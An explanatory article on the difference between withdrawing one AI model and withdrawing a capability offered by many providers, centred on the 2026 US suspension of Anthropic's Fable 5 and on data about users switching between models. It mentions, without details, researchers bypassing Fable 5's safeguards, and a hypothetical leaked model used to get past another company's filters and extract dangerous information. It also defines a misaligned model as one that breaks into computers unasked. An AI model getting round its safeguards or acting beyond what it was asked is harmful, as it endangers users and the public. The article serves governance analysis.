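# Withdrawing one AI model versus withdrawing a capability that many providers offer

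## What is the difference between withdrawing a model and withdrawing a capability?

AI companies sometimes withdraw a model after release because it behaves badly, people misuse it or a government orders them to. A company can do this in an afternoon, but it ends access to only one product, and people may still be able to do the same things with other companies' models. Withdrawing a capability would mean ending access to it everywhere it is offered, and possibly no one is able to do that. The phrase "shutting it down" can refer to either.

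Withdrawing a model makes one system unavailable, but the capability remains available if other providers' models have it. Suppose a company switches off a model that finds security flaws in computer code. An engineer who was using it to check a payment system can open an account with a rival and have a list of flaws the same day, and so can a criminal who was looking for a way into that system. In June 2026, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, suspended Claude Fable 5 on a US government order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, rival models could find the same flaws, so users could have switched in this way.

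### Models, weights and providers

A model is a program that has learned to do things from data instead of following hand-written rules. Most of what follows concerns general-purpose models, each of which can write, program, summarise and answer questions. Such a model consists of connected units, and a number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that training adjusts these weights when the model makes mistakes. People can copy the finished weights like any other data, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model.

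A provider is an organisation that lets others use a model, whether or not it trained the model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for instance, all offer Anthropic's models through their cloud services. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers. Users send requests and get answers back but never receive the weights, so the provider can end access. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer that releases weights can no longer decide who gets access, watch how they use the model or roll back a release that went wrong. A leak or theft of weights has much the same effect.

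A capability is something AI systems can do to a stated standard, whichever model does it. The main example here is finding exploitable software flaws. A substitute is another model that does the same task well enough for the user to switch to it. Users judge this for themselves, and may accept a model much worse than the one withdrawn.

A misaligned AI system pursues ends or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Misalignment differs from capability because it concerns what a system tends to do rather than what it is able to do. Two models might be equally good at finding flaws, but if only one of them breaks into computers that nobody asked it to test, only that one is misaligned.

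### Who orders it, who complies, what remains

Model withdrawal means ending access to one named model, temporarily or permanently. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) places it at the far end of a range of emergency measures. A developer can start by blocking particular users, capping the number of requests, filtering outputs or forbidding certain uses. Shutdown comes after these, and ranges from pulling the model from the market to cutting power to the machines that run it to destroying the model. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay within 16 hours, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica within three days. Neither had been out long enough for many other products to depend on it, and O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw a model once many products do.

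Withdrawing a capability means making it unavailable from every provider and from copies that people already hold. This is easy to confuse with a milder measure, in which a developer tries to train a dangerous skill out of its own model. If the training works, it weakens only that model.

Withdrawing a model differs from withdrawing a capability in who can order it, who must comply, and what people can still do afterwards. All three depend on which providers offer the capability.

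| Where the capability sits | Who can order its withdrawal | Who must comply | What people can still do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hosted provider | The provider, or a government with authority over it | That provider and any cloud company offering its model | Use the results they already have, and wait for another developer to catch up |
| Several hosted providers | Each provider for its own model; a government for the providers within its reach | Every provider | Whatever the least cooperative provider still offers |
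| Published weights | Nobody, in practice, for all copies; the developer can take down its own download page | Every holder of a copy | Everything the model could do, given a copy and the hardware to run it |

If only one company offers a capability, through a model it hosts itself, it can withdraw the capability by switching off the model, and it needs nobody's agreement. But a company tends not to remain the only provider. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a "proliferation problem" in which capabilities spread because a developer releases weights openly, another laboratory reproduces the result, or somebody steals the model.

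Once several providers offer a capability, each can withdraw only its own model. O'Brien and colleagues expect a shutdown to break some of the applications that customers have built on the model and to send those customers to competitors. Switching is reasonable for the customers, but it keeps the capability in use while the company that withdrew its model loses their business.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it no longer controls who can use the model. O'Brien and colleagues leave such models out of their scheme because the restrictions they discuss are "largely unenforceable" there. The table's condition about hardware still matters, though. Tse and colleagues note that running and adapting the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the people who can exploit a downloaded copy are mostly well-resourced. This limits the number of users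 but doesn't give anyone a way to stop them.

### Two meanings of "reversible"

Arguments about releasing AI models often depend on whether the release is reversible, which can mean two things. It can mean that the provider can withdraw the model, which reverses the deployment, or that the world can return to its earlier state, in which nobody could use AI for a given task, which reverses the capability's arrival.

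Most of the literature on open weights is about withdrawing the model. Tse and colleagues call open release one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise notes that no one can roll back all copies of a model once its weights are public. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks as spreading "internationally and irreversibly" from that moment. All this is right, but hosting a model guarantees only that its deployment is reversible, not that everything is.

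Withdrawing a model can leave others with the means to rebuild it. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University trained Meta's LLaMA model on sample answers from one of OpenAI's hosted models, in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT for less than $600. They later took the resulting model, Alpaca, offline because of concerns about cost and safety, but Anderljung and colleagues report that the code and instructions for rebuilding it stayed on a public website. Even if OpenAI had switched off its own model, others would still have had the answers it had already given, which had proved useful for training an imitation.

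O'Brien and colleagues work through a hypothetical case with the same outcome. Company C hosts a very capable model behind careful filters. The weights of another company's model, "OpenModel", have leaked, and people use OpenModel to devise attacks that get past Company C's filters. Company C's model starts giving out dangerous information, including a process for developing airborne rabies. The company removes everyone's access to its model. The removal works, but OpenModel and the dangerous answers already given out remain in circulation. Company C then obtains a copy of OpenModel, trains its defences against it, tests the result and puts its own model back into service, without trying to remove either from circulation. Meanwhile, the industry holds emergency meetings on whether other companies' models need to be withdrawn too.

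Even if a hosted model can always be switched off, that may be a poor guide to what switching it off will achieve.

### Where a capability begins and ends

A model has a name and a set of weights, so an order to withdraw it is at least clear. An order to withdraw a capability has to say what counts as having it. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a technical paper on transferring capabilities between models, offers a formal definition. A model $M$ has the capability $\psi$ if

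$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; p \sim P_M}\left[\, m_\psi(M; q, p) \,\right] \geq \tau$$

Here $Q$ is a range of tasks, $P_M$ is a range of ways to phrase a task for the model, and $m_\psi$ is a score for the model's performance. The left side is the average score over tasks and phrasings, and $\tau$ is the threshold it has to reach. The paper also requires performance to stay significantly above the threshold and to be robust to small changes in wording, so that a chance success does not count.

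The definition of a capability includes a threshold that someone has to choose. Suppose three providers each offer one model, and a tester gives every model 100 programs with one known flaw in each. Model A finds 20 of the flaws, model B finds 35 and model C finds 60 (the numbers are invented). If the threshold is 50 per cent, only C has the capability, and its provider can withdraw the capability without the others. At 30 per cent, the providers of B and C both have to act, and at 10 per cent all three do. The choice of test programs also matters, since more models will reach the threshold if the flaws are easy to find.

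In the dispute over Fable 5, several providers had the capability at a lower standard, but only Anthropic had it at a higher one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the flaws that had prompted the government's order, and that every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. The same announcement describes Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a commercial interest in the results, so there is reason for some caution about exactly which models could do what.

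One possible standard is what researchers call marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Anthropic's proposed scale for judging ways around safeguards works on a similar principle, and gives a low score for "capability gain" where widely available tools would help the user just as much. This is sensible for ranking incidents, but awkward as a definition of what to withdraw, because each new substitute lowers the marginal risk of all the others even as more people become able to do the dangerous thing.

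Withdrawing a capability also requires separating the dangerous skill from the useful ones around it. This may be easy with a narrow system. Anderljung and colleagues mention researchers who set a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules and got more than 40,000 candidates. A regulator could name that use and forbid it. Separation is harder with general-purpose models because they acquire their skills together, and the skill that writes working software also helps to write malicious software. According to Anthropic, the technique that alarmed the government was essentially to ask the model to read a body of code and fix any flaws. Defenders make that request every day, but an attacker can use it to find flaws and leave them unfixed.

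Anthropic's repair shows how hard it is to block only the harmful uses of such a skill. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reports that it blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. But the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic was separating allowed uses from forbidden ones within its own product, on servers it fully controlled. A rule for every provider would have to make the same distinction across products built differently, and it couldn't rely on a classifier where people run their own copies.

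A list of the models that have a capability also goes out of date quickly. *The Master Key Hypothesis* distinguishes capabilities that a model lacks, which need further training, from latent ones, which come out with the right prompt or adjustment. Anderljung and colleagues describe ways users have gotten more out of models after release, such as telling a model to reason step by step or connecting it to a calculator and a search engine. They add that nobody can test a general-purpose model for everything it might be good at. A model could therefore test below a capability threshold in March and above it in June, with the same weights, because somebody found a better way to use it.

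### The question for a misaligned system

The case for withdrawal is different when the problem is the system's own behavior. Suppose a company discovers that its deployed model is misaligned and has been taking actions that nobody asked for and that its users would have refused. Does that call for withdrawing the model or the capability?

If only one model has the fault, ending access to it seems to be enough. The capability can stay available, which is convenient because users can switch to a substitute without the fault. This no longer works if the substitutes have a shared fault, meaning a dangerous tendency found in models from several providers, because users who switch will still face the same problem. O'Brien and colleagues consider a smaller version of this problem within a single company. They suggest that the developer also withdraw one or more older versions when it is unclear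 whether going back to an older version would solve the problem.

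## What happens when one hosted model is switched off?

Switching a model off is the last of five kinds of measure that a provider hosting it can take, which O'Brien and colleagues call "deployment corrections". The measures differ mainly in who can still use the model afterwards, and for what.

| Measure | What the provider does | Who can still use the model |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Blocks particular people or groups, or admits only those on an approved list | Everyone else, or only those on the list |
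| Limits on frequency | Caps requests per hour, or the number of users or applications | Most people, but less often |
| Limits on features | Filters outputs, shortens the text the model can take in at once, stops customers from retraining it | Everyone, in a weaker version |
| Limits on use cases | Forbids high-stakes applications, or cuts the model off from the web and other software | Everyone, for the permitted purposes |
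| Shutdown | Takes the model off the market, cuts its power or destroys it, and may bar its return until an independent review | Nobody, while it lasts |

A provider can combine usage limits with exemptions for approved customers. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, Company A raises the hourly limit on each customer's requests, which lets customers run automated agents without interruption. Somebody uses those agents to destabilise the government of a small country. Company A restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services and energy companies, then spends several months identifying the culprits before lifting it again. The model stays on the market throughout because the harm came from how much people could use it.

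The milder measures require information that a shutdown doesn't, and this mattered a great deal in June 2026. To block a group of users, a provider has to know who belongs to it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that it is easier to identify paying customers than people who reach the model through someone else's application, and that identifying the latter may require identity checks and data sharing between companies.

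### The steps of a shutdown

O'Brien and colleagues borrow their procedure from cybersecurity, where companies plan for break-ins before they happen. It starts with a trigger, which is evidence the company has agreed in advance to act on, such as proof that somebody has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The evidence might come from automated monitoring, routine tests, outside researchers or a newspaper. An analyst works out whether the alarm is real, false or the result of an authorised test, and reports real ones to the head of security.

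Somebody then has to decide whether to switch the model off. O'Brien and colleagues don't say who, but they want the company to settle this beforehand. They mention Toyota's production line, which any worker can stop by pulling a cord, and suggest automatic responses where a human would be too slow. After the decision, the company notifies the authorities, other developers whose models may have the same problem, and its customers, starting with those for whom an interruption could be dangerous.

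Customers who relied on the model need a fallback, which could be an older model, ordinary software or human staff. The company and its customers should arrange this in advance and write it into their contracts. Meanwhile, the company looks for the cause, repairs it, tests the repair (perhaps with outside certification) and restores service. Restoring service can take much longer than finding the cause if several authorities are involved in the decision. O'Brien and colleagues compare this with the COVID-19 vaccine trials, where AstraZeneca paused after a participant fell ill and needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one trial.

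Two early withdrawals were much simpler. Microsoft pulled Tay because of its toxic posts, and Meta pulled Galactica because it produced false information. O'Brien and colleagues expect later withdrawals to do more harm because, over time, more people come to rely on a model and start to use it for more sensitive work. In some industries, a shutdown could then cause serious economic damage or even deaths. Customers, shareholders and possibly regulators would have reasons to press the company to keep the model running.

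### Three days of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went on general sale with heavy safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while a small number of organisations received the less restricted Mythos 5 for defensive work. These organisations belonged to Project Glasswing, a programme that had given selected companies access to an earlier Mythos model since April to find and fix flaws in their own software.

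*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on a call about something else. They sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, whom he spoke to the same day. Jassy also stressed that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, but the government acted against only one company's models.

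On Friday the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or take the models off the market. The two sides disagree about what happened. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an official complained that the company did not take the request seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a demand to pull Fable 5, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

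The bypass may not have been the government's only concern. The Washington Post, as cited by Herrera and Nolan, reported that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. It also reported that officials were unhappy that Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos, because they suspected the company of having ties to China. Fortune (2026) also relays a report that officials suspected Chinese access to Mythos, though it was unclear what evidence they had. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised this with the company.

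### How a rule about nationality closed the model to everyone

The order came at 5:21 pm Eastern time in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the letter required a licence before anyone outside the United States, or any foreign national inside it, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

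The order allowed Americans to keep using both models and restricted only foreign nationals. Under the "deemed export" rule in US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it, even inside the United States. The order therefore covered foreign students, foreign engineers at American companies and Anthropic's own foreign staff. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic says it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the company could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone.

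A nationality check at login might not have been enough anyway. Greenberg Traurig notes that a foreign employee could reach the model indirectly, through an internal tool or automated agent that sends requests to it. *Total Recall*, an analysis by the business consultancy Forrester, adds that Anthropic would also have had to show that its customers could keep foreign nationals out and that resellers were doing so.

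Simon Willison, a programmer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute to see when it would stop answering. It stopped at 9:59 pm, a little over four and a half hours after the letter arrived. He then got an error message with an instruction to use Claude Opus 4.8 instead. All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, so ordinary customers had an immediate fallback, although they had no warning and no chance to test it. The fallback was also cheaper, as FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) puts the price of Fable 5's output at twice that of the Opus models.

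### Repair and return

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington over the weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. The government's conditions for lifting the order weren't entirely clear. An official had told Axios that the model needed to stay locked down until the government's own security systems were stronger, which might take a few weeks. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods.

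Access came back in stages. On 26 June, two weeks after the shutdown, the government let an approved list of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Such a list is one of the milder measures in O'Brien and colleagues' scheme. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 began returning to users worldwide the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). It returned first to Anthropic's own products and developer platform, with the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow as quickly as possible. Wider access to Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners was still under discussion.

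Fable 5 was on sale for three days, then unavailable for more than eighteen days. It came back with a new classifier. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 handles the request instead.

This repair limits the model's features, and its drawbacks continue after the suspension. Anthropic had already set its classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, so that a person who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. It had made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The new classifier blocks additional harmless requests, and Anthropic says it will try to reduce these false alarms over time.

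Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, along with faster reports of serious bypasses and computing power for government testing. The company presents these commitments as an extension of its existing work. It's hard to say how much they contributed to the decision, or whether the classifier would have been enough without them. The Commerce Department had never explained the controls by the time the models returned, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026).

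### Could other models do the same?

Anthropic's main objection to the order was that other models could match the behaviour in Amazon's report. According to the account of Anthropic's comparison test, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, were among the models that identified the same flaws. These three also reproduced the one exploit demonstration, as did other models including Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4.

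Opus 4.8 appears in both results, and Anthropic's error message directed users to it when Fable 5 was suspended. If the results are right, the suspension moved users to a model that could already do what had alarmed the government.

The result calls for caution partly because Anthropic has an interest in it. The company also doesn't say how many attempts each model needed or how much help it got. A single exploit is a small sample, and the task seems to have been easy, since even Haiku 4.5, the smallest model on the list, could do it. An easy task can't show how the models compare on hard ones, where Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better than any other model.

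In making the government's case, administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, Mythos. If so, GPT-5.5's ability to match the examples in Amazon's report would matter little, because attackers could have used the same workaround to get much more out of Fable 5. Anthropic denies this and says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

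There is little independent evidence to settle the matter. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That would count against the officials' version because the center is part of the department that issued the order. But this is Anthropic's summary of the researchers' view, and it concerns the safeguards, not the comparison with other models. Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* reports that outside experts who took the company's side told the White House that Fable 5 was "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Their argument was informed, but it was part of a lobbying effort.

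Anthropic's account seems better supported than the officials', because Anthropic named the models and described the result, while the officials were anonymous and gave no details that an outsider could check. But the evidence covers only the flaws in one report. The behaviour Amazon documented was probably widely available, but some doubt remains about what else the technique could have reached.

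### What the suspension cost

Security teams complained first. On Sunday, 14 June, more than a hundred executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google wrote to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, asking them to lift the ban. They argued that the ban had "taken the best models away from defenders" with no real risk to justify it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told the same outlet that companies had been using Mythos to find flaws and test defences before attackers caught up, and that the halt cut this short. She also expected blunt restrictions to slow repairs, split up teams that depend on foreign staff and push some people into less transparent workarounds.

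This complaint and Anthropic's test result can both be true, because they concern different products. Approved defenders would have lost little by switching if other models had matched Mythos 5, but it had abilities that no rival offered, which also gave the government more reason to worry about who could use it. Somebody who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards in the way Amazon described may have got only what any of several other models would have given them. If so, the suspension hurt Mythos 5's defenders most and did little to hinder attackers. Nobody has estimated how many flaws went unrepaired in those two weeks.

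The disruption was probably small for most businesses. Forrester judged that a substantial impact on corporate teams was unlikely, because many companies had tried the models but few had built them into products. When Anthropic objected to recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", it was counting everyone who had access, and few of them had time to come to depend on the model in three days. Companies that had already connected their systems to Fable 5 did have work to do. Greenberg Traurig advised clients to find every tool that called either model, including any set to adopt the newest release automatically, and to check whether their own policies and promises to customers allowed them to switch to another.

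The cost to Anthropic is also difficult to find in its accounts. In the prospectus for its public share offering, the company lists the June suspension among the government actions that could harm its business, and warns that similar measures could seriously damage its reputation. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) gives no figure for revenue lost to the suspension. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45 per cent in three months, which was slow growth for the company. He attributes the slowdown to Fable 5's rules on keeping customer data, unpopular Opus models, a strong rival from OpenAI and possibly the season, and doesn't mention the suspension. But the suspension fell almost entirely in the second quarter, so third-quarter revenue could only reflect its after-effects. Mowshowitz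 counts Anthropic as profitable on its second-quarter operating income, so the lost weeks don't seem to have done it great damage.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated the damage by running its financial model of Anthropic before and after the order. Its central forecast for annualised revenue in May 2027 was $93 billion both times, partly because Claude Code, Anthropic's fast-growing programming product, ran on models that the order did not cover. But the estimated chance of a share sale before late May 2027 fell from about 88 to 78 per cent, and the low end of the forecast for the company's market value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. That low end recovered to about $720 billion after the controls ended. FutureSearch expected some of the damage to last, because investors had learned that the government could switch off the company's best product at short notice. These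 figures are one forecaster's estimates, not measured losses.

"Cheap" seems about right for the business cost of this suspension, with the defenders' losses as the main exception, but largely because Fable 5 was three days old. Customers still had the arrangements they had used the week before, and Opus 4.8 was already running. None of this would hold for a model that hospitals and banks had spent a year building into their systems. Forrester warns that switching models takes engineering work even with a fallback in place, because models behave differently. Tay, Galactica and Fable 5 were all withdrawn within days of release, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' prediction is about models in use for much longer.

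## Where do the users of a withdrawn model go?

When a provider withdraws a model, some of the model's users switch to another one and the rest stop using the capability. Economists call the share of use that moves to substitutes the diversion ratio. The higher this ratio is, the less the withdrawal reduces total use of the capability.

Suppose a model carries a share $s$ of all use of a capability, and a fraction $d$ of that use moves elsewhere when the provider switches the model off. The withdrawn model loses $s$, but its substitutes gain $sd$, so total use falls by

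$$s - sd = s(1 - d)$$

If the withdrawn model accounts for 30 per cent of all use and 90 per cent of that use moves elsewhere, total use falls by 0.30 × 0.10, or 3 per cent. If only half of it moves, total use falls by 15 per cent, and if none of it moves, total use falls by the full 30 per cent.

A substitute counts only if it meets the standard that defines the capability. An engineer who moves to a model that finds far fewer flaws is still using AI, but perhaps no longer using the capability, so traffic figures can overstate $d$. The ratio is also an average over all use, so a fall of 3 per cent could consist entirely of casual users who didn't bother to switch, while a determined criminal carried on with a rival's model.

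### Why some users don't switch

The most obvious reason is that nothing else is as good. This was true for the approved defenders who lost Mythos 5 in June 2026, at least by Anthropic's account of what the model could do.

Switching also takes work, and the amount depends on how an application uses the model. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for code changes that programmers made because OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had retired a model. Where an application only sent prompts to the model, the median change added six lines of code. The median was 63 lines for applications that let the model use tools and 155 for those that had it search a collection of documents. It was nearly 700 for applications built on a fine-tuned model, one that the customer has trained further on its own data, because that training has to be redone on the replacement. Even simple applications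 sometimes need more than a new model name in the code, because some replacements reject settings that the old model accepted.

Contracts can also make it harder for users to switch. A company may have promised its customers that only certain providers will handle their data, so Greenberg Traurig told clients in June to check their commitments before switching.

Rivals may also lack the computing power to serve all the displaced users. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, suggests that limited capacity may restrict how much of the market any one provider can capture. Capacity probably matters less when users can move to open-weight models, since many companies can host the same one. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, counted 14 open models that had at least ten hosts each in late 2025, while most closed models had only one provider.

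Habit may do more than code to keep people who chat with a model from switching to another. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of users who campaigned to keep OpenAI's GPT-4o, argues that people who use one model for a long time develop practices and expectations that may not transfer to another, even if it can do the same things.

### What studies of switching have found

To measure $d$ properly, a researcher would randomly give some users access to a model, deny it to others and compare the two groups. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge this, but they had no such experiment. They and Fradkin instead studied what happened to existing models when a new one came out, which is the reverse of a withdrawal.

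Both studies use data from OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers a single connection to hundreds of models and publishes how many tokens, or word fragments, each one processes. Fradkin collected daily figures for about 250 models from January to April 2025 and followed what happened when Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro and when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The method assumes that nothing else disturbed the market at the same time, and that the release didn't bring people to OpenRouter or drive them away.

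When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped at once, while use of rival models such as GPT-4o barely changed. Demirer and colleagues, who extended the data to December 2025, describe the switch as nearly one for one. The same thing happened a few months later with Claude 4 Sonnet. But Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, gained a lot of traffic without any visible loss to its competitors, and so did xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, which one popular programming tool offered for free.

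These results suggest that withdrawing the two models would have different effects. If the users of Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from its predecessor, they would presumably go back to it, so $d$ would be high and most of the use would stay with Anthropic. The traffic that Gemini 2.0 Flash attracted seems to have been new, so some of it might stop if Google withdrew the model. But once people have built something with a new model, they have a new reason to look for a replacement, so release data probably understate $d$.

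Some users don't switch models even when switching is easy. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, which summarizes a workshop where Fradkin presented this work, describes it as surprising that older models often keep their users, given how little effort it takes to swap models on OpenRouter. It suggests that trying alternatives may be expensive, that people may have built their applications around one model, or that the models may differ in ways that matter to their users.

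A customer who already uses several models should find it easier to lose one. Fradkin found that two programming tools and two chat applications on OpenRouter each used a mix of models. Demirer and colleagues' firm-level data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service are less encouraging. The share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 per cent in mid-2023 to nearly 50 per cent in mid-2025, but most of these firms still concentrated over 90 per cent of their use on a single model and seem to have been experimenting with the others.

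The two findings are compatible, because an application can have thousands of users who prefer different models. The Azure figures don't reliably show how many providers a firm used, though, because OpenAI's were the only widely used models on Azure at the time. A firm with two models there may have depended on OpenAI for both, while a firm with one may also have had an Anthropic account that Microsoft couldn't see. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a 2026 journal version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, again finds that no single model dominates across all uses.

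Kim's study is closer to a real withdrawal because the old models stopped working. Among the code changes that named a replacement, only 8 per cent moved to another provider. Around 70 per cent stayed with the provider that had retired the model, usually on its recommended successor, and 16 per cent added a second provider. Customers whose applications had broken were no more likely to leave than the rest.

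These figures show where people go when they switch, but they aren't enough to calculate $d$ because they leave out use that stopped altogether. An abandoned application would leave no such change in the code.

Kim also found that switching is slow. Programmers made an estimated 82 per cent of the changes after the shutdown date, although the providers had usually given months of notice. Of these late changes, 9 per cent came within a week of the shutdown and 55 per cent within three months. The diversion ratio could therefore be fairly low in the first week and much higher after three months. Some of the delay is harmless, since some applications weren't in active use, and only 40 per cent of the genuine late changes were repairs to something that had broken.

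### Eighteen days without Fable 5

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, it directed users to Opus 4.8, so their easiest option was to stay with Anthropic.

*Quantitative Analysis*, a post on a personal website, adds up OpenRouter's traffic by vendor for each week of June. The vendor figures below are percentages of the prompt tokens that users sent.

| | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
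|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1 | 20.7 | 17.7 | 17.6 |
| Google | 10.5 | 8.7 | 7.7 | 7.3 |
| OpenAI | 3.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek | 28.9 | 24.5 | 25.3 | 22.1 |
| Tencent | 13.6 | 13.2 | 11.3 | 10.6 |
| MiniMax | 12.0 | 15.6 | 11.6 | 11.3 |
| Xiaomi | 12.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 15.1 |
| Zhipu (GLM) | 0 | 0 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| All traffic (trillion tokens) | 24 | 29 | 32 | 32 |

Anthropic's traffic fell by about 5 per cent, from 5.95 trillion tokens in the week of Fable 5's release to 5.63 trillion in the last week of June. Even without Fable 5, Anthropic was handling roughly a fifth more traffic than in the week before the release, when it had about 4.6 trillion tokens (19.1 per cent of 24 trillion). These figures support a milder reading than the post's conclusion that GLM-5.2, a new open-weight model from the Beijing company Zhipu, took most of what Anthropic lost.

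One would expect this if most of Fable 5's users moved to Opus 4.8 or another Claude model, but it doesn't prove that they did. Moving between Claude models leaves Anthropic's total unchanged, and there is no way to calculate a diversion ratio without Fable 5's own weekly traffic. OpenAI gained about 0.6 trillion tokens a week between the second week and the last, nearly twice what Anthropic lost, and some of this may have been Fable 5 users moving to GPT-5.5. The vendor totals don't separate GPT-5.5 from OpenAI's other models and have no entry for Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K2.7.

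The table's zeros for Zhipu can't be right, because the post's own daily figures show an older Zhipu model, GLM-5.1, handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June. With GLM-5.1 included, Zhipu's share rose from a little over 1 per cent in the week of the shutdown to about 7 per cent at the end of the month. The listed vendors' shares also add up to nearly 100 per cent in the first two weeks, leaving almost no room for Moonshot or Alibaba, although both have popular models on OpenRouter.

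Reports conflict on when GLM-5.2 came out, which matters for judging whether the shutdown sent people to Zhipu. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, puts the launch one day after Anthropic cut off access, which would be 13 June. *Quantitative Analysis* says Zhipu announced the model on 16 June and published its weights on 17 June, but it also describes 16 June as one day after the ban, which is impossible. Most likely, Zhipu launched the model on 13 June, it reached OpenRouter on 16 June, when its first traffic appears, and the weights followed a day later. The launch date seems fairly secure because it comes from a newspaper report written that month. Only *Quantitative Analysis* gives a date for the weights.

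For the first three days after the shutdown, Zhipu had only GLM-5.1 on OpenRouter, and traffic to it fell below its usual level: 42 billion tokens on Saturday, 36 billion on Sunday and 50 billion on Monday. The surge began on Tuesday, when GLM-5.2 appeared, and the new model soon settled at around 300 billion tokens a day. This looks more like the effect of a launch than of a withdrawal. Fradkin found the same rapid rise after successful releases in 2025, when no rival had been withdrawn. The suspension may still have helped, since some people who had meant to build on Fable 5 were looking for an alternative, but these data can't show how much.

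Token counts also exaggerate GLM-5.2's gains from some rivals. According to *Quantitative Analysis*, GLM-5.2 uses about 42,000 tokens for the same work that takes GPT-5.5 16,000. A programmer who moves a job from GPT-5.5 to GLM-5.2 therefore adds more than twice as many tokens to Zhipu's total as OpenAI loses. Opus 4.8 uses 41,000, so token counts are a fairer measure of moves from that model.

### What came back in July

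Fable 5 returned on 1 July on less generous terms. Rambler's *Пользователи оказались недовольны возвращением ИИ Fable 5* (2026) reports that subscribers could use it until 7 July for up to half of their weekly allowance, and then had to pay for it separately. Anthropic had promised two weeks of access as part of a subscription, but subscribers got about ten days, three before the shutdown and seven after it.

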